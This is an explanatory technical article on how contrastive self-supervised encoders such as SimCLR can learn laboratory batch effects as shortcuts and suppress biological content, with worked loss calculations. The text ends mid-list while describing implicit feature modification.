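# Shortcut learning in contrastive representations: how batch effects get encoded as if they were signal

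## What are batch effects, and how does contrastive learning work?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on data without labels. The network, or encoder, turns each input (a photograph, a microscope image, a stretch of speech) into a vector of numbers called an embedding or representation. The encoder processes two altered copies of each input, and training adjusts its weights so that the embeddings of the two copies end up close together and those of different inputs end up far apart. Researchers then use the embeddings for other purposes, such as grouping cells by the drug they received or finding tissue slides that resemble a given one.

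This procedure does not specify which properties of the input the encoder should use to match the two copies. Laboratory data come in batches, which are groups of samples produced together under the same technical conditions. Batch effects are systematic differences between batches that are unrelated to what is being studied, such as those caused by a brighter lamp or a fresh bottle of stain. Two copies of one image share both its content and its batch, so an encoder may match them by either. Matching them by batch would be a shortcut, which means using a feature that solves the training task but is not the one the designers wanted the encoder to learn.

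### Wells, plates, runs and laboratories

Batch effects are easiest to picture in a cell screen, an experiment in which a laboratory gives thousands of small cell populations different treatments and photographs the results. *RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) describes a screen that Recursion, a drug-discovery company, built specifically to study batch effects. The cells grew on plates with 384 wells in a 16-by-24 grid, but the experimenters used only the inner 308 because the surroundings affect the outer wells most. On every plate, one well stayed untreated, 30 held controls, and 277 each received a different siRNA, a short RNA molecule that lowers the activity of a target gene. Four plates covered all 1,108 treatments. Recursion ran this design 51 times on four types of human cell, with at least a week between runs, producing 125,510 images.

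Although the design never changed, images from the same run look alike to the naked eye whatever the treatment, while a treatment's effect is often hard to see. Differences between runs make treatments harder to identify in new runs. Sypetkowski and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on labeled images to name the treatment in each one. It was right on 91.1% of test images from the runs it had trained on, and on 75.1% of those from new runs.

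The run is only one level at which batches form. In *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling*, Arevalo, Su and colleagues (2024) describe images as coming from regions within a well, wells as grouped into plates, plates into experimental runs, and runs into laboratories. They treat both the run and the laboratory as batches, and note that the right definition depends on the data. Even within one laboratory, lamp intensity, stain concentration and the number of cells seeded in a well can drift unintentionally, and reagent lots differ slightly. A badly mixed stain might affect a single plate, a weak lamp every plate in that run, and a new reagent lot every run that uses it.

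Batch effects do more harm when they correlate with the content than when they are pure noise, which more data would average out. RxRx1 is a mild example. For operational reasons, Recursion split the 1,108 treatments into four fixed groups of 277. Treatments in the same group always share a plate, though their positions on it are random. Within a run, anyone who could recognise the plate could therefore narrow the possible treatments from 1,108 to 277 without looking at the cells. The plate is a technical confounder here, meaning a property of how the data were acquired that varies with the content or can be mistaken for it.

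In the worst case, batch and biology coincide completely. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* (2025) describes clinical studies so poorly designed that the two could not be told apart. Machine-learning models reached high accuracy on those data in training, but the data and conclusions later proved useless. Careful protocols help, but some batch effects usually remain even after thorough standardisation.

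In machine learning, "batch" also means the set of items that a network processes in one training step. To avoid confusion, Fredin Haslum, Matsoukas and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata-guided Consistency Learning for High Content Images*, call this set a "mini-batch", while Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, call the experimental kind a "bio-batch". A mini-batch and a bio-batch need not overlap much. A mini-batch of 256 images drawn at random from RxRx1 would contain images from nearly all of the 51 runs and, on average, from about 146 of the 204 plates. The make-up of a mini-batch matters because contrastive learning draws its comparisons from it.

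### One training step of SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the best-known contrastive method for images. For a mini-batch of *N* images from the screen, one training step goes as follows.

1. A program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image. It crops a random part and resizes it to the original dimensions, distorts the colours at random, and blurs the result by a random amount. That gives 2*N* views.
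2. The encoder *f* turns every view *x* into an embedding *h* = *f*(*x*), in the standard version a vector of 2,048 numbers.
3. A small extra network, the projection head *g*, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z* = *g*(*h*) of 128 numbers.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of *z* vectors. This is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. The length of the vectors plays no part.
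5. A loss function turns the similarities into a single number, and the optimiser changes the weights of *f* and *g* slightly so as to lower it.

For the loss, each view takes a turn as the anchor. The other view of the same image is its positive. All the remaining views, 2(*N* − 1) of them, are its negatives, so nobody has to choose negatives by hand. For an anchor *i* with positive *j* the loss is

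$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, *z* with a subscript is the projected vector of that view, *k* runs over all 2*N* views except the anchor itself (so the positive is among them), and τ, the temperature, is a positive constant that the researcher sets in advance. The loss for the whole mini-batch is the average over all 2*N* anchors.

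The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works as the probability that the model assigns to the true positive when choosing among 2*N* − 1 views. The loss is close to zero when this probability is close to 1. If all views were equally similar to the anchor, the loss would be log(2*N* − 1), about 6.2 for *N* = 256. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the numerator pulls the two views of an item together, while the denominator pushes different items apart, which prevents the trivial solution of giving every input the same embedding. The paper describes the same scheme for gene-expression data, where a view is a cell's list of gene counts with, for instance, some of the counts replaced by zeros.

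The temperature τ controls how much the closest negatives count. Suppose *N* = 256, the positive has similarity 0.8 and all 510 negatives have similarity 0. At τ = 0.1, the positive gets a probability of 0.85 and the loss is 0.16. At τ = 0.5, the same embeddings give a probability below 0.01 and a loss of 4.6. If one negative instead had similarity 0.7, it would count about 1,100 times as much in the denominator as a negative at 0 when τ = 0.1, but only four times as much when τ = 0.5. At a low temperature, the loss therefore mostly pushes the anchor away from the few negatives that resemble it.

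Chen and colleagues measured how the choice of τ affects the embedding. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings to name the object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. At τ = 0.1, the network picked the right positive 87.8% of the time and the classifier's accuracy was 64.4%. At τ = 0.05, the network picked the right positive 90.5% of the time, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 59.7%. A network can therefore get better at picking the positive while its embedding becomes less useful for recognizing objects.

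After training, SimCLR's users discard the projection head and keep *h*. Chen and colleagues found that *h* gave accuracy more than 10 percentage points higher than *z* did, probably because *z* loses information about whatever the alterations change. When they added random rotations to the training, a small network could predict an image's rotation from *h* with 67.6% accuracy but from *z* with only 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So a nuisance that training removes from *z*, the vector that enters the loss, may remain in *h*, the embedding that people use.

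The loss itself is older than SimCLR. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named it InfoNCE, and Chen and colleagues' version (which they call NT-Xent) differs mainly in using cosine similarity and a temperature. Van den Oord and colleagues also worked out what the loss estimates. Write *c* for the anchor and *x* for a candidate. At the optimum, the score that the model gives to the pair is proportional to

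$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

which is how much more probable the candidate is as a partner of this anchor than as a random draw from the pool of negatives. From this follows a bound on the mutual information *I* between anchor and positive, that is, on how much knowing one reveals about the other: *I* ≥ log *M* − *L*, with *M* the number of candidates and *L* the average loss. Lowering the loss raises this lower bound. The formula contains no term for what the shared information is about.

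### What counts as a shortcut

The standard account of shortcuts comes from supervised learning, where the training data have labels. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. A standard benchmark here is a random portion of the same data, held back for testing. The regularity a shortcut relies on is present in that portion too, so the shortcut passes the test, and only data from another source can expose it.

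The classic example comes from chest X-rays, where the cue was technical. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia in scans from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the two systems combined, but 0.815 on scans from a third system in Indiana.

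Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so sorting the scans by hospital, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital identified 99.95% of the NIH scans, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pneumonia network scored much lower on each hospital separately (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH) than on the two combined, as one would expect if much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart.

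Zech and colleagues then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals while holding the overall rate constant. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on internal scans and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on internal scans and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana scans. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the internal rise is hard to explain except by the hospital cue.

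Contrastive learning trains a network to pick out the positive, without labels. A shortcut is therefore any unintended feature that the two views share and most negatives lack, rather than one that correlates with a label. Chen and colleagues suspected that colour was a shortcut in ordinary photographs, because different crops of one picture have nearly the same distribution of colours, and that distribution alone is enough to tell pictures apart. Strengthening the random colour distortion from an eighth of the default to the full default raised the accuracy of the linear classifier from 59.6% to 63.2%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels. They also guarded against a shortcut from their hardware. Some layers of the network rescale its internal values by averages over the images on the same processor. Both views of an image were on one processor, so the network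 could have used those averages to match them. Chen and colleagues averaged over all processors instead.

### Training without negatives

Many of the image models that researchers have since tested for batch effects were trained by methods other than contrastive learning. The most common is self-distillation, in the form of DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). DINO uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The teacher processes two large crops of an image, and the student processes these and several small ones. Training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. DINO has no negatives, so it needs another way to stop all images from getting the same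 output. It subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, which keeps any one component from dominating, and sharpens them with a low temperature, which keeps them from becoming uniform. In pathology, for example, *PathOrchestra* (2025), a model for tissue slides, was trained with DINO's successor, DINOv2, which adds further terms to the loss.

Usage varies on whether DINO counts as contrastive learning. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues apply the term to any method that compares two views of an item, though they admit that this is not entirely standard. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) classes DINO as non-contrastive. The narrower usage is more helpful here because DINO has no negatives, so a remedy that works by changing them cannot be applied to it. Its positive pairs are much the same as in SimCLR. Both views come from one image, and hence from the same well,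 plate and run, and Tong and colleagues point out that the standard objectives were not designed to separate biology from batch.

Masked autoencoding trains an encoder without comparing views. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that cuts each image into patches and hides about 75% of them at random. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a small second network, the decoder, which is discarded after training, predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels in the hidden patches. This loss gives the encoder no direct reason to tell plates apart, because it does not require any image to be distinguished from the others. But the pixels of a stained cell depend on the lamp and the stain, so the decoder can fill in the hidden patches more easily if the encoder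 captures both from the visible ones.

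## Why does encoding the batch lower the contrastive loss?

The contrastive loss falls when the positive becomes easier to pick out from the other candidates. Encoding the plate helps by ruling out every candidate from another plate. How much it helps depends on how many candidates remain.

### The saving from four plates

For example, an anchor might have 256 candidates, 64 from each of four plates. The one positive is a view of the same image as the anchor, so it is among the 64 from the anchor's plate.

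If an encoder gives every image the same embedding, all 256 candidates are equally likely. The positive gets a probability of 1/256, and the loss is ln 256 = 5.55 (ln is the natural logarithm). If the encoder instead captures only the plate, images from the same plate have identical embeddings and images from different plates have very different ones. The 192 candidates from other plates then get negligible probability, and the 64 from the anchor's plate share the rest equally. The loss falls to ln 64 = 4.16, a reduction of ln 4 = 1.39.

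Suppose the cells have four equally common phenotypes, meaning visible forms such as round or elongated. An encoder that captures only the phenotype also leaves 64 candidates and also lowers the loss by 1.39. The loss depends only on similarities between embeddings, so its value is the same whether the encoder captures batch or phenotype.

| What the encoder captures | Candidates left | Loss | Saving |
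|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 5.55 | 0 |
| Plate only | 64 | 4.16 | 1.39 |
| Phenotype only | 64 | 4.16 | 1.39 |
| Plate and phenotype | 16 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

The last row assumes that every phenotype is equally common on every plate. An encoder that already captures the phenotype perfectly can then lower the loss by another 1.39 by capturing the plate, because 63 of the negatives have the anchor's phenotype and separating them from the positive by any means lowers the loss. *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* (Yu, 2025) calls this problem class collision, which occurs in a drug screen when some of the negatives received the same drug as the anchor. When those negatives come from other plates, the encoder can use the plate to distinguish them from the positive. If each phenotype instead occurred on only one plate, either feature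 alone would bring the loss to 4.16, and adding the other would not lower it further.

With *K* candidates from *B* equally common batches, the loss falls from ln *K* to ln(*K*/*B*), so the saving is

$$\ln K - \ln \frac{K}{B} = \ln B$$

*K* cancels out, which means that a larger mini-batch does not reduce the saving. Doubling the number of batches adds ln 2 = 0.69.

### Where the formula holds

The formula assumes that all batches are equally common. If batch *b* supplies a share *p* of the images, an anchor from it has *Kp* candidates left. The average loss over anchors therefore falls by −Σ *p* ln *p*, the entropy of the batches. With four plates that supply 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the images, the loss falls by only 0.59, because most of the candidates usually come from the same plate as the anchor.

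The formula also assumes that each batch supplies many candidates in fixed proportions. With four plates, drawing candidates at random changes the average reduction in loss only from 1.39 to 1.38, but the difference is larger with many batches. RxRx1, the siRNA screen described above, has 51 runs. Among 256 random candidates, about five negatives would come from the anchor's run. An encoder that captured only the run would lower the loss from 5.55 to about 1.7, a reduction of 3.8 compared with the formula's ln 51 = 3.93. Everything else in the image could then lower the loss by at most the remaining 1.7. With 4,096 candidates, the reduction from capturing the run would be almost exactly 3.93, but a loss of about 4.4 would remain. Recognising all 1,108 treatments would lower the loss more than recognising the run, but the run is easier to detect.

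A further assumption is that the encoder identifies the batch without error from either view. If the plates it identifies from the two views match only 90% of the time, with the mismatches spread evenly over the other three plates, encoding the batch can lower the loss by at most 0.95. This limit falls to 0.14 at 50% agreement and to zero at 25%, which is chance.

Finally, the similarities must be able to differ enough for candidates from other plates to add almost nothing to the loss. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) split the SimCLR loss into a term that pulls the two views together and a term that spreads the embeddings out. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding already minimizes the first term, so encoding the plate can lower only the second, by sending images from the four plates in four different directions. At best, any two of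 these directions have a cosine similarity of −1/3. At a temperature of 0.1, that is enough separation for practically the full reduction of 1.39, while at 0.5 the reduction is 1.20.

### Why both views carry the same batch

Encoding the batch lowers SimCLR's contrastive loss because both views of an image are made from a single recording, and so come from the same plate. Yu points out that augmented pairs of microscope images are therefore still likely to share batch effects, which makes the standard method prone to learning technical variation.

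The two views can differ more in content than in batch. Two crops of one well may show different cells, and those cells may respond differently to the same drug, but a weak stain dims every cell in the well. Contrastive learning is designed to favour features that the views share in this way. Van den Oord and colleagues wanted their method to keep what distant parts of a signal have in common and discard local detail and noise, reasoning that features which persist over a long stretch, such as the objects in an image or the story line of a book, are often the interesting ones. A batch effect that covers the whole image also persists in this way.

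The augmentations used to create the views could in principle remove batch information, but the usual ones remove only part of it. Cropping and flipping don't change brightness or colour, and blurring removes fine detail but not overall intensity. When Chen and colleagues tested augmentations one at a time on photographs, the network could identify the positive almost perfectly, but no single augmentation produced a good embedding. Combining augmentations made the task harder and the embedding much better.

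Even the full SimCLR recipe leaves low-level cues in place. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) used a second network, called a lens, to alter images so as to remove the features that make the training task easy. The lens's changes suggested that colours and fine texture (high-frequency patterns) were important shortcuts for SimCLR. On test images whose shape suggested one object and whose texture suggested another, SimCLR's embedding led to the shape answer in only 28.86% of cases, compared with over 40% when the lens was used. These were photographs, and texture is not itself a batch effect, but a camera's noise and focus also alter fine texture.

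SimCLR's colour distortion includes random brightness changes, which work against brightness differences between batches of microscopy images. Brightening or dimming each view by its own random amount makes the brightness of one view a poorer predictor of the other's. It does not remove batch differences in focus or cell density.

### Batch information as mutual information

The saving is also a lower bound on the mutual information between the two views. The bound given above is ln *K* − *L*, where *L* is the loss and ln *K* is the loss of an encoder that captures nothing. In the four-plate example, capturing the plate therefore contributes ln 4 nats to the bound, or 2 bits. For comparison, van den Oord and colleagues note that a class label with 1,024 categories carries 10 bits, while an image may contain thousands.

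Their derivation of the bound used an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved the bound without that approximation in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, for candidates drawn independently. They also stress that the bound can never exceed ln *K*, however much information the views share.

Information about the plate counts like any other, because contrastive learning has no labels. As *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) explains, the second view takes the place of the label that the encoder would otherwise learn to predict. Whatever that view contains, including its plate, becomes part of the target. If both views reveal the batch *Z* without error, the information they share splits exactly into two parts:

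$$I(v_1; v_2) = H(Z) + I(v_1; v_2 \mid Z)$$

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the views, *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the batches, which equals ln *B* when they are equally common, and the last term is the information the views still share once the batch is known. An extra unit of information in either term lowers the attainable loss by the same amount.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, showed how closely the embedding follows what the views share. They made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph. One view was a run of frames, and the other was a single image that shared only the digit, its position or the background with those frames. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings, with ten classes each for digits and backgrounds, so guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. When the views shared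 only the digit, the error was 16.8% for digits and 88.6% for backgrounds. When they shared only the background, the error was 88.6% for digits and 51.7% for backgrounds. The digit was visible in both cases, but the embedding encoded it only when it helped to match the views.

Tian and colleagues conclude that good views share all the information the later task needs and as little else as possible. They call any other shared information excess noise. Whether information about the plate counts as noise depends on the task. It does for someone studying drugs, but an engineer looking for faulty plates would need it.

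Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that with a finite number of independent candidates, InfoNCE is a bound on a different quantity, which stays below the mutual information. The small shortfall with random draws from four plates (1.38 against 1.39) is an example. They argue that contrastive learning works because it learns the probability ratio given above, *p*(*x* | *c*)/*p*(*x*). The encoder still has an incentive to encode the plate under this account. In the four-plate example, the ratio is 4 for any candidate from the anchor's plate and 0 for the rest, and an encoder needs the plate to reproduce it.

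Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained invertible encoders, whose input can always be recovered from the embedding. All such encoders therefore have the same, maximal mutual information. Even so, contrastive training made the digits easier for a linear classifier to recognise, while an encoder deliberately trained to be unhelpful did worse than raw pixels. The amount of information alone therefore does not determine which features are easy to use. That also depends on the network's architecture and on how training proceeds. Similarly, the ln *B* calculation gives the reward for capturing the batch, not the probability that a particular network will capture it or that the batch will then displace the content (feature suppression, the subject of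 the next section).

### When the saving disappears

Encoding the plate does not lower the contrastive loss if the augmentations remove all trace of it from at least one of the two views, because the anchor's plate then does not help identify the positive. If they remove only part of the trace, encoding the plate still lowers the loss, but by less, as the figures for 90% and 50% agreement show. One remaining cue can be enough. If a plate differs from the others in both brightness and focus, randomising the brightness achieves little as long as the encoder can identify the plate by its focus.

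Simply making the views less alike is not a safe substitute. Tian and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of small patches from the same photograph and moved the patches further apart. Accuracy on later tasks rose until the offset reached 128 pixels, then fell as the patches shared too little content. Moving patches apart on a microscope image would also reduce the shared content, but both patches would still come from the same plate. Strongly distorting intensity carries a different risk, because the amount of stain in a cell may be part of the drug's effect.

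Even when encoding the batch does not lower the contrastive loss, the embedding may contain batch information. This information may remain in *h* even if the projection head discards it, as rotation information did in the SimCLR experiment above.

When all the data come from a single batch (*B* = 1), the saving is ln 1 = 0, because every candidate has the same plate and the plate rules out none of them. *Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the general principle that holding a variable *Z* fixed across all the pairs in a comparison removes its effect and leaves the conditional information *I*(*v*₁; *v*₂ | *Z*) as the quantity to maximise. The saving depends on the set of candidates, not the whole collection, so drawing an anchor's negatives from its own batch also makes the saving zero when the data come from many batches.

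Using a single plate removes only the differences between plates. Wells near the edge may still differ from those in the middle, and the lighting may have drifted while the microscope imaged the plate. Encoding either difference can lower the contrastive loss for the same reason that encoding the plate does. An encoder trained on one plate has also never processed images from another, so nothing in its training prevents a new stain or lamp from shifting its embeddings.

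## When does the batch crowd out the content?

Contrastive training sometimes produces embeddings that encode the batch but not the content. This is called feature suppression, where the embedding loses one usable feature because another already solves the training task. Encoding the batch does less harm when the embedding also keeps the content, because a later classifier can then use the content and ignore the batch.

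### Suppressing and distinguishing a feature

Robinson, Sun and colleagues defined the idea formally in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021). In their model, several independent features, such as colour and shape, together determine each input. The encoder *f* maps the input to a point on a sphere of radius 1. If one feature stays at a value *z* while the others vary at random, the embeddings follow a distribution on the sphere, written μ(· | *z*).

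- The encoder suppresses the feature if μ(· | *z*) is the same for every value *z*.
- It distinguishes the feature if the distributions for any two different values do not overlap at all.

When some cells received drug A and others drug B, an encoder suppresses the treatment if the embeddings of the two groups have exactly the same distribution, so that no classifier can predict the drug from them better than by guessing. It distinguishes the treatment if the two groups occupy separate regions. Many encoders will do neither, because the two distributions differ but overlap.

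*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines suppression more broadly. The researcher chooses some target features, and the encoder suppresses them if no linear function of the embedding can reproduce all of them exactly. An embedding that contains the treatment only in a nonlinear form would count as suppressing it under this definition but not under Robinson and colleagues'. The newer definition is closer to what experiments measure, which is usually the accuracy of a linear classifier, but almost any real embedding would count as suppressing its target features to some degree.

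### Two encoders with the same minimal loss

Robinson and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that, for any feature, some encoder that suppresses it and some encoder that distinguishes it both minimize InfoNCE. Even perfect training therefore does not guarantee that the embedding contains the content.

The proof uses the loss in the limit of unlimited negatives, where (after subtracting a constant) it becomes

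$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

Here *x* and *x*⁺ are the two views and *x*⁻ is a random negative. The first term is zero when both views have the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly.

Suppose each feature's value is a point on a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere, with all points equally likely. An encoder could then output only the colour. Both views have the same colour, so the first term is zero, and colours cover the sphere evenly, so the second is at its minimum. An encoder that outputs only the shape does equally well, even though it distinguishes shape and the colour encoder suppresses it.

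These assumptions fit a batch label poorly. A plate label takes one of a few values, so an encoder that outputs only the plate maps all images to a few points instead of covering the sphere. In the four-plate example above, that encoder's loss was 4.16, and adding the phenotype lowered it to 2.77. The proposition would apply more directly to a technical trace that differs from image to image, such as a slow drift in lighting combined with uneven staining. The independence assumption can also fail. In RxRx1, the plate narrows down the possible treatments, so an embedding of the plate alone still contains some information about treatment.

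The proposition also assumes that both views preserve every feature. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) argue in *InfoNCE* that real augmentations, such as cropping an image to a few pixels, change all the underlying factors by varying amounts. This could favour the batch, because cropping often changes it less than the content.

### Experiments with planted features

Robinson and colleagues tested whether suppression happens in practice using Trifeature, a set of 100,000 synthetic images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values each. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings and left out the usual colour distortions, so that colour stayed the same in both views of an image. They then trained linear classifiers to predict each feature from the frozen embeddings. When an encoder had a lower contrastive loss, the classifiers predicted colour better but shape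 and texture worse.

A repeat of the test used seven encoders and STL-digits, a dataset that overlays nine copies of a handwritten digit on a photograph of an object. Lower loss was associated with better readout of the digit and worse readout of the object.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the encoders differed in temperature or in how strongly training emphasised hard negatives. To make the losses comparable, Robinson and colleagues recomputed them all at a temperature of 0.5, which probably favours encoders trained near that temperature. Those encoders also happened to encode colour well. The results show that an encoder with a lower loss can embed the content worse, but not that lowering the loss further in a single training run would worsen the embedding.

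In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues controlled the strength of the competing feature. They put nine copies of a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digits the training set contained. With more distinct digits, SimCLR's embedding became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects. A network trained on the same images with object labels was hardly affected, so the digits did not simply hide the objects.

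Another experiment used images of two digits on a blank canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of a linear classifier at recognising a 20-pixel digit on its own.

| Width of the other digit in training | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
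| 40 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
| 70 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 99.0 |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature the small digit was almost entirely lost. Accuracy also fell abruptly, from 98.3% to 24.9%, as the other digit grew from 40 to 60 pixels.

The random bits in Chen and colleagues' experiment are the closest analogue to a batch label. They drew a random integer for each image and added its binary digits as extra channels, one per digit, with the same value at every pixel. The augmentations altered only the colour channels, so both views carried the same integer. Adding a few bits sharply lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers on the embedding. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the photograph completely.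 Changing the loss or the mini-batch size did not prevent this. BYOL, a method without negatives, was also affected in preliminary tests, while a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was affected much less.

A few bits are enough because each anchor is compared with a limited number of candidates. Among 256 candidates, on average one negative shares the anchor's value if the integer has 8 bits. With 15 bits, fewer than one anchor in a hundred has such a negative. The integer alone then brings the loss almost to zero, so encoding the photograph can lower it only slightly further. Larger mini-batches help only slowly, because each additional bit requires twice as many candidates. Chen and colleagues calculate that 30 bits would require a mini-batch of more than a billion.

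By this measure, real batches can carry enough information to matter. RxRx1 has 204 plates, so plate identity carries 7.7 bits. With 256 random candidates, only about 1.25 negatives come from the anchor's plate, and an encoder that captured the plate perfectly would lower the loss from 5.55 to about 0.7. With only four plates, plate identity would carry 2 bits, and the encoder could lower the loss much further by learning the content.

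In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with a visible mark. They put a different random patch in the top left corner of every image, covering a ninth of it. On STL-10, a set of photographs with ten classes, the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR's embedding fell by 60 percentage points to 10%, which is chance. On ImageNet it fell from about 15% to 0.1%, also chance. A masked autoencoder's accuracy barely changed on either set, and on STL-10 it was 56.1% with the patches, 0.65 points higher than without. The two models used different networks, so their absolute accuracies are not strictly comparable, but their changes from clean images are. When Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from SimCLR's embeddings, they recovered the patch and little else.

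### Temperature and hard negatives

Suppression depends partly on how difficult it is to pick out the positive. Robinson and colleagues varied this difficulty by changing the temperature and by using hard negative sampling. Like a low temperature, hard negative sampling puts more emphasis on the negatives most similar to the anchor, but it does so by making them more common among the candidates. The parameter β controls how strongly it favors these negatives.

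On Trifeature, a high temperature or small β gave good colour readout and poor shape and texture readout. A low temperature or large β had the opposite effect. Colour was the easy feature, since even an untrained network allowed accurate colour readout. On STL-digits, training with easy negatives made object readout worse than before training.

An encoder that captures only colour gives all red images similar embeddings. The hardest negatives for a red anchor are then other red images, and colour does not separate them from the positive. Concentrating the loss on these negatives rewards the encoder for capturing shape or texture, but reduces the reward for capturing colour. Robinson and colleagues proved, under similar assumptions, that every optimal encoder suppresses a feature that has the same value in all candidates. Changing the temperature or using hard negatives therefore made the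 encoder capture one feature better and another worse in these experiments.

The two-digit experiment is consistent with this. With the other digit at 60 pixels, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit from 24.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy on the larger digit remained above 97%. So a lower temperature can improve one feature without much loss in the other. But even at the lower temperature, accuracy on the small digit still fell to 39.9% when the other digit reached 80 pixels.

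### Why training drops the harder feature

Proposition 1 shows that the loss permits suppression, but not why training would lead to it. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) proposes, in a three-step argument, that training gets stuck.

1. If the embedding has few dimensions, even the best one must discard some information about the input.
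2. Adding zeros to the end of every embedding gives it more dimensions without changing any similarity. The loss therefore stays the same, and if its gradient was zero before, it is still zero.
3. The best possible loss hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so the padded embedding can have a loss close to the minimum while still lacking the discarded information.

Li and colleagues describe such points as local minima, where no small change lowers the loss. Their formal result is weaker, because the points could also be saddle points, where some small changes do lower the loss and training may find them. Training could therefore stall with features missing, but the result does not establish how often it does.

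Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, instead looked at which of the loss's many minima training tends to reach. They analysed a linear encoder with a variant of the contrastive loss, on inputs containing a class feature and several irrelevant ones. When the embedding is too small for all the features, some minima still include the class feature, but the minimum with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most across the data. In simulations with gradient descent, the encoder lost the class feature once an irrelevant feature varied more.

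A larger embedding should help in this case, and Xue and colleagues tested this by adding one random bit to CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.67% with the narrowest network to 38.51% with the widest, though a wider network may also do better for other reasons. They also proved that if every image has its own irrelevant feature, and the augmentations disturb the class feature but not the irrelevant one, the smallest-weight solution drops the class feature however large the embedding is.

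This second case partly resembles a microscopy screen, except that hundreds of images share a plate's stain rather than each having its own. The theory also depends on gradient descent favouring small weights, which Xue and colleagues say is unsettled for this kind of problem.

*Whence the Voice?* (2026) contains a related result for models that match sounds to their sources in video. With two sources, the one that starts with the higher similarity receives most of the gradient, and the model hardly learns the weaker one. Part of this effect comes from a thresholding step specific to the method, so it is not a general theorem about contrastive learning.

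### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to make the encoder use additional features without giving up those it already uses. The method changes the embeddings during training and leaves the images unchanged.

1. The encoder computes the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negatives as usual.
2. The program shifts each negative's embedding a distance ε towards the anchor's, and the positive's embedding the same distance in the opposite direction. Among all shifts of that length, these raise the loss most.
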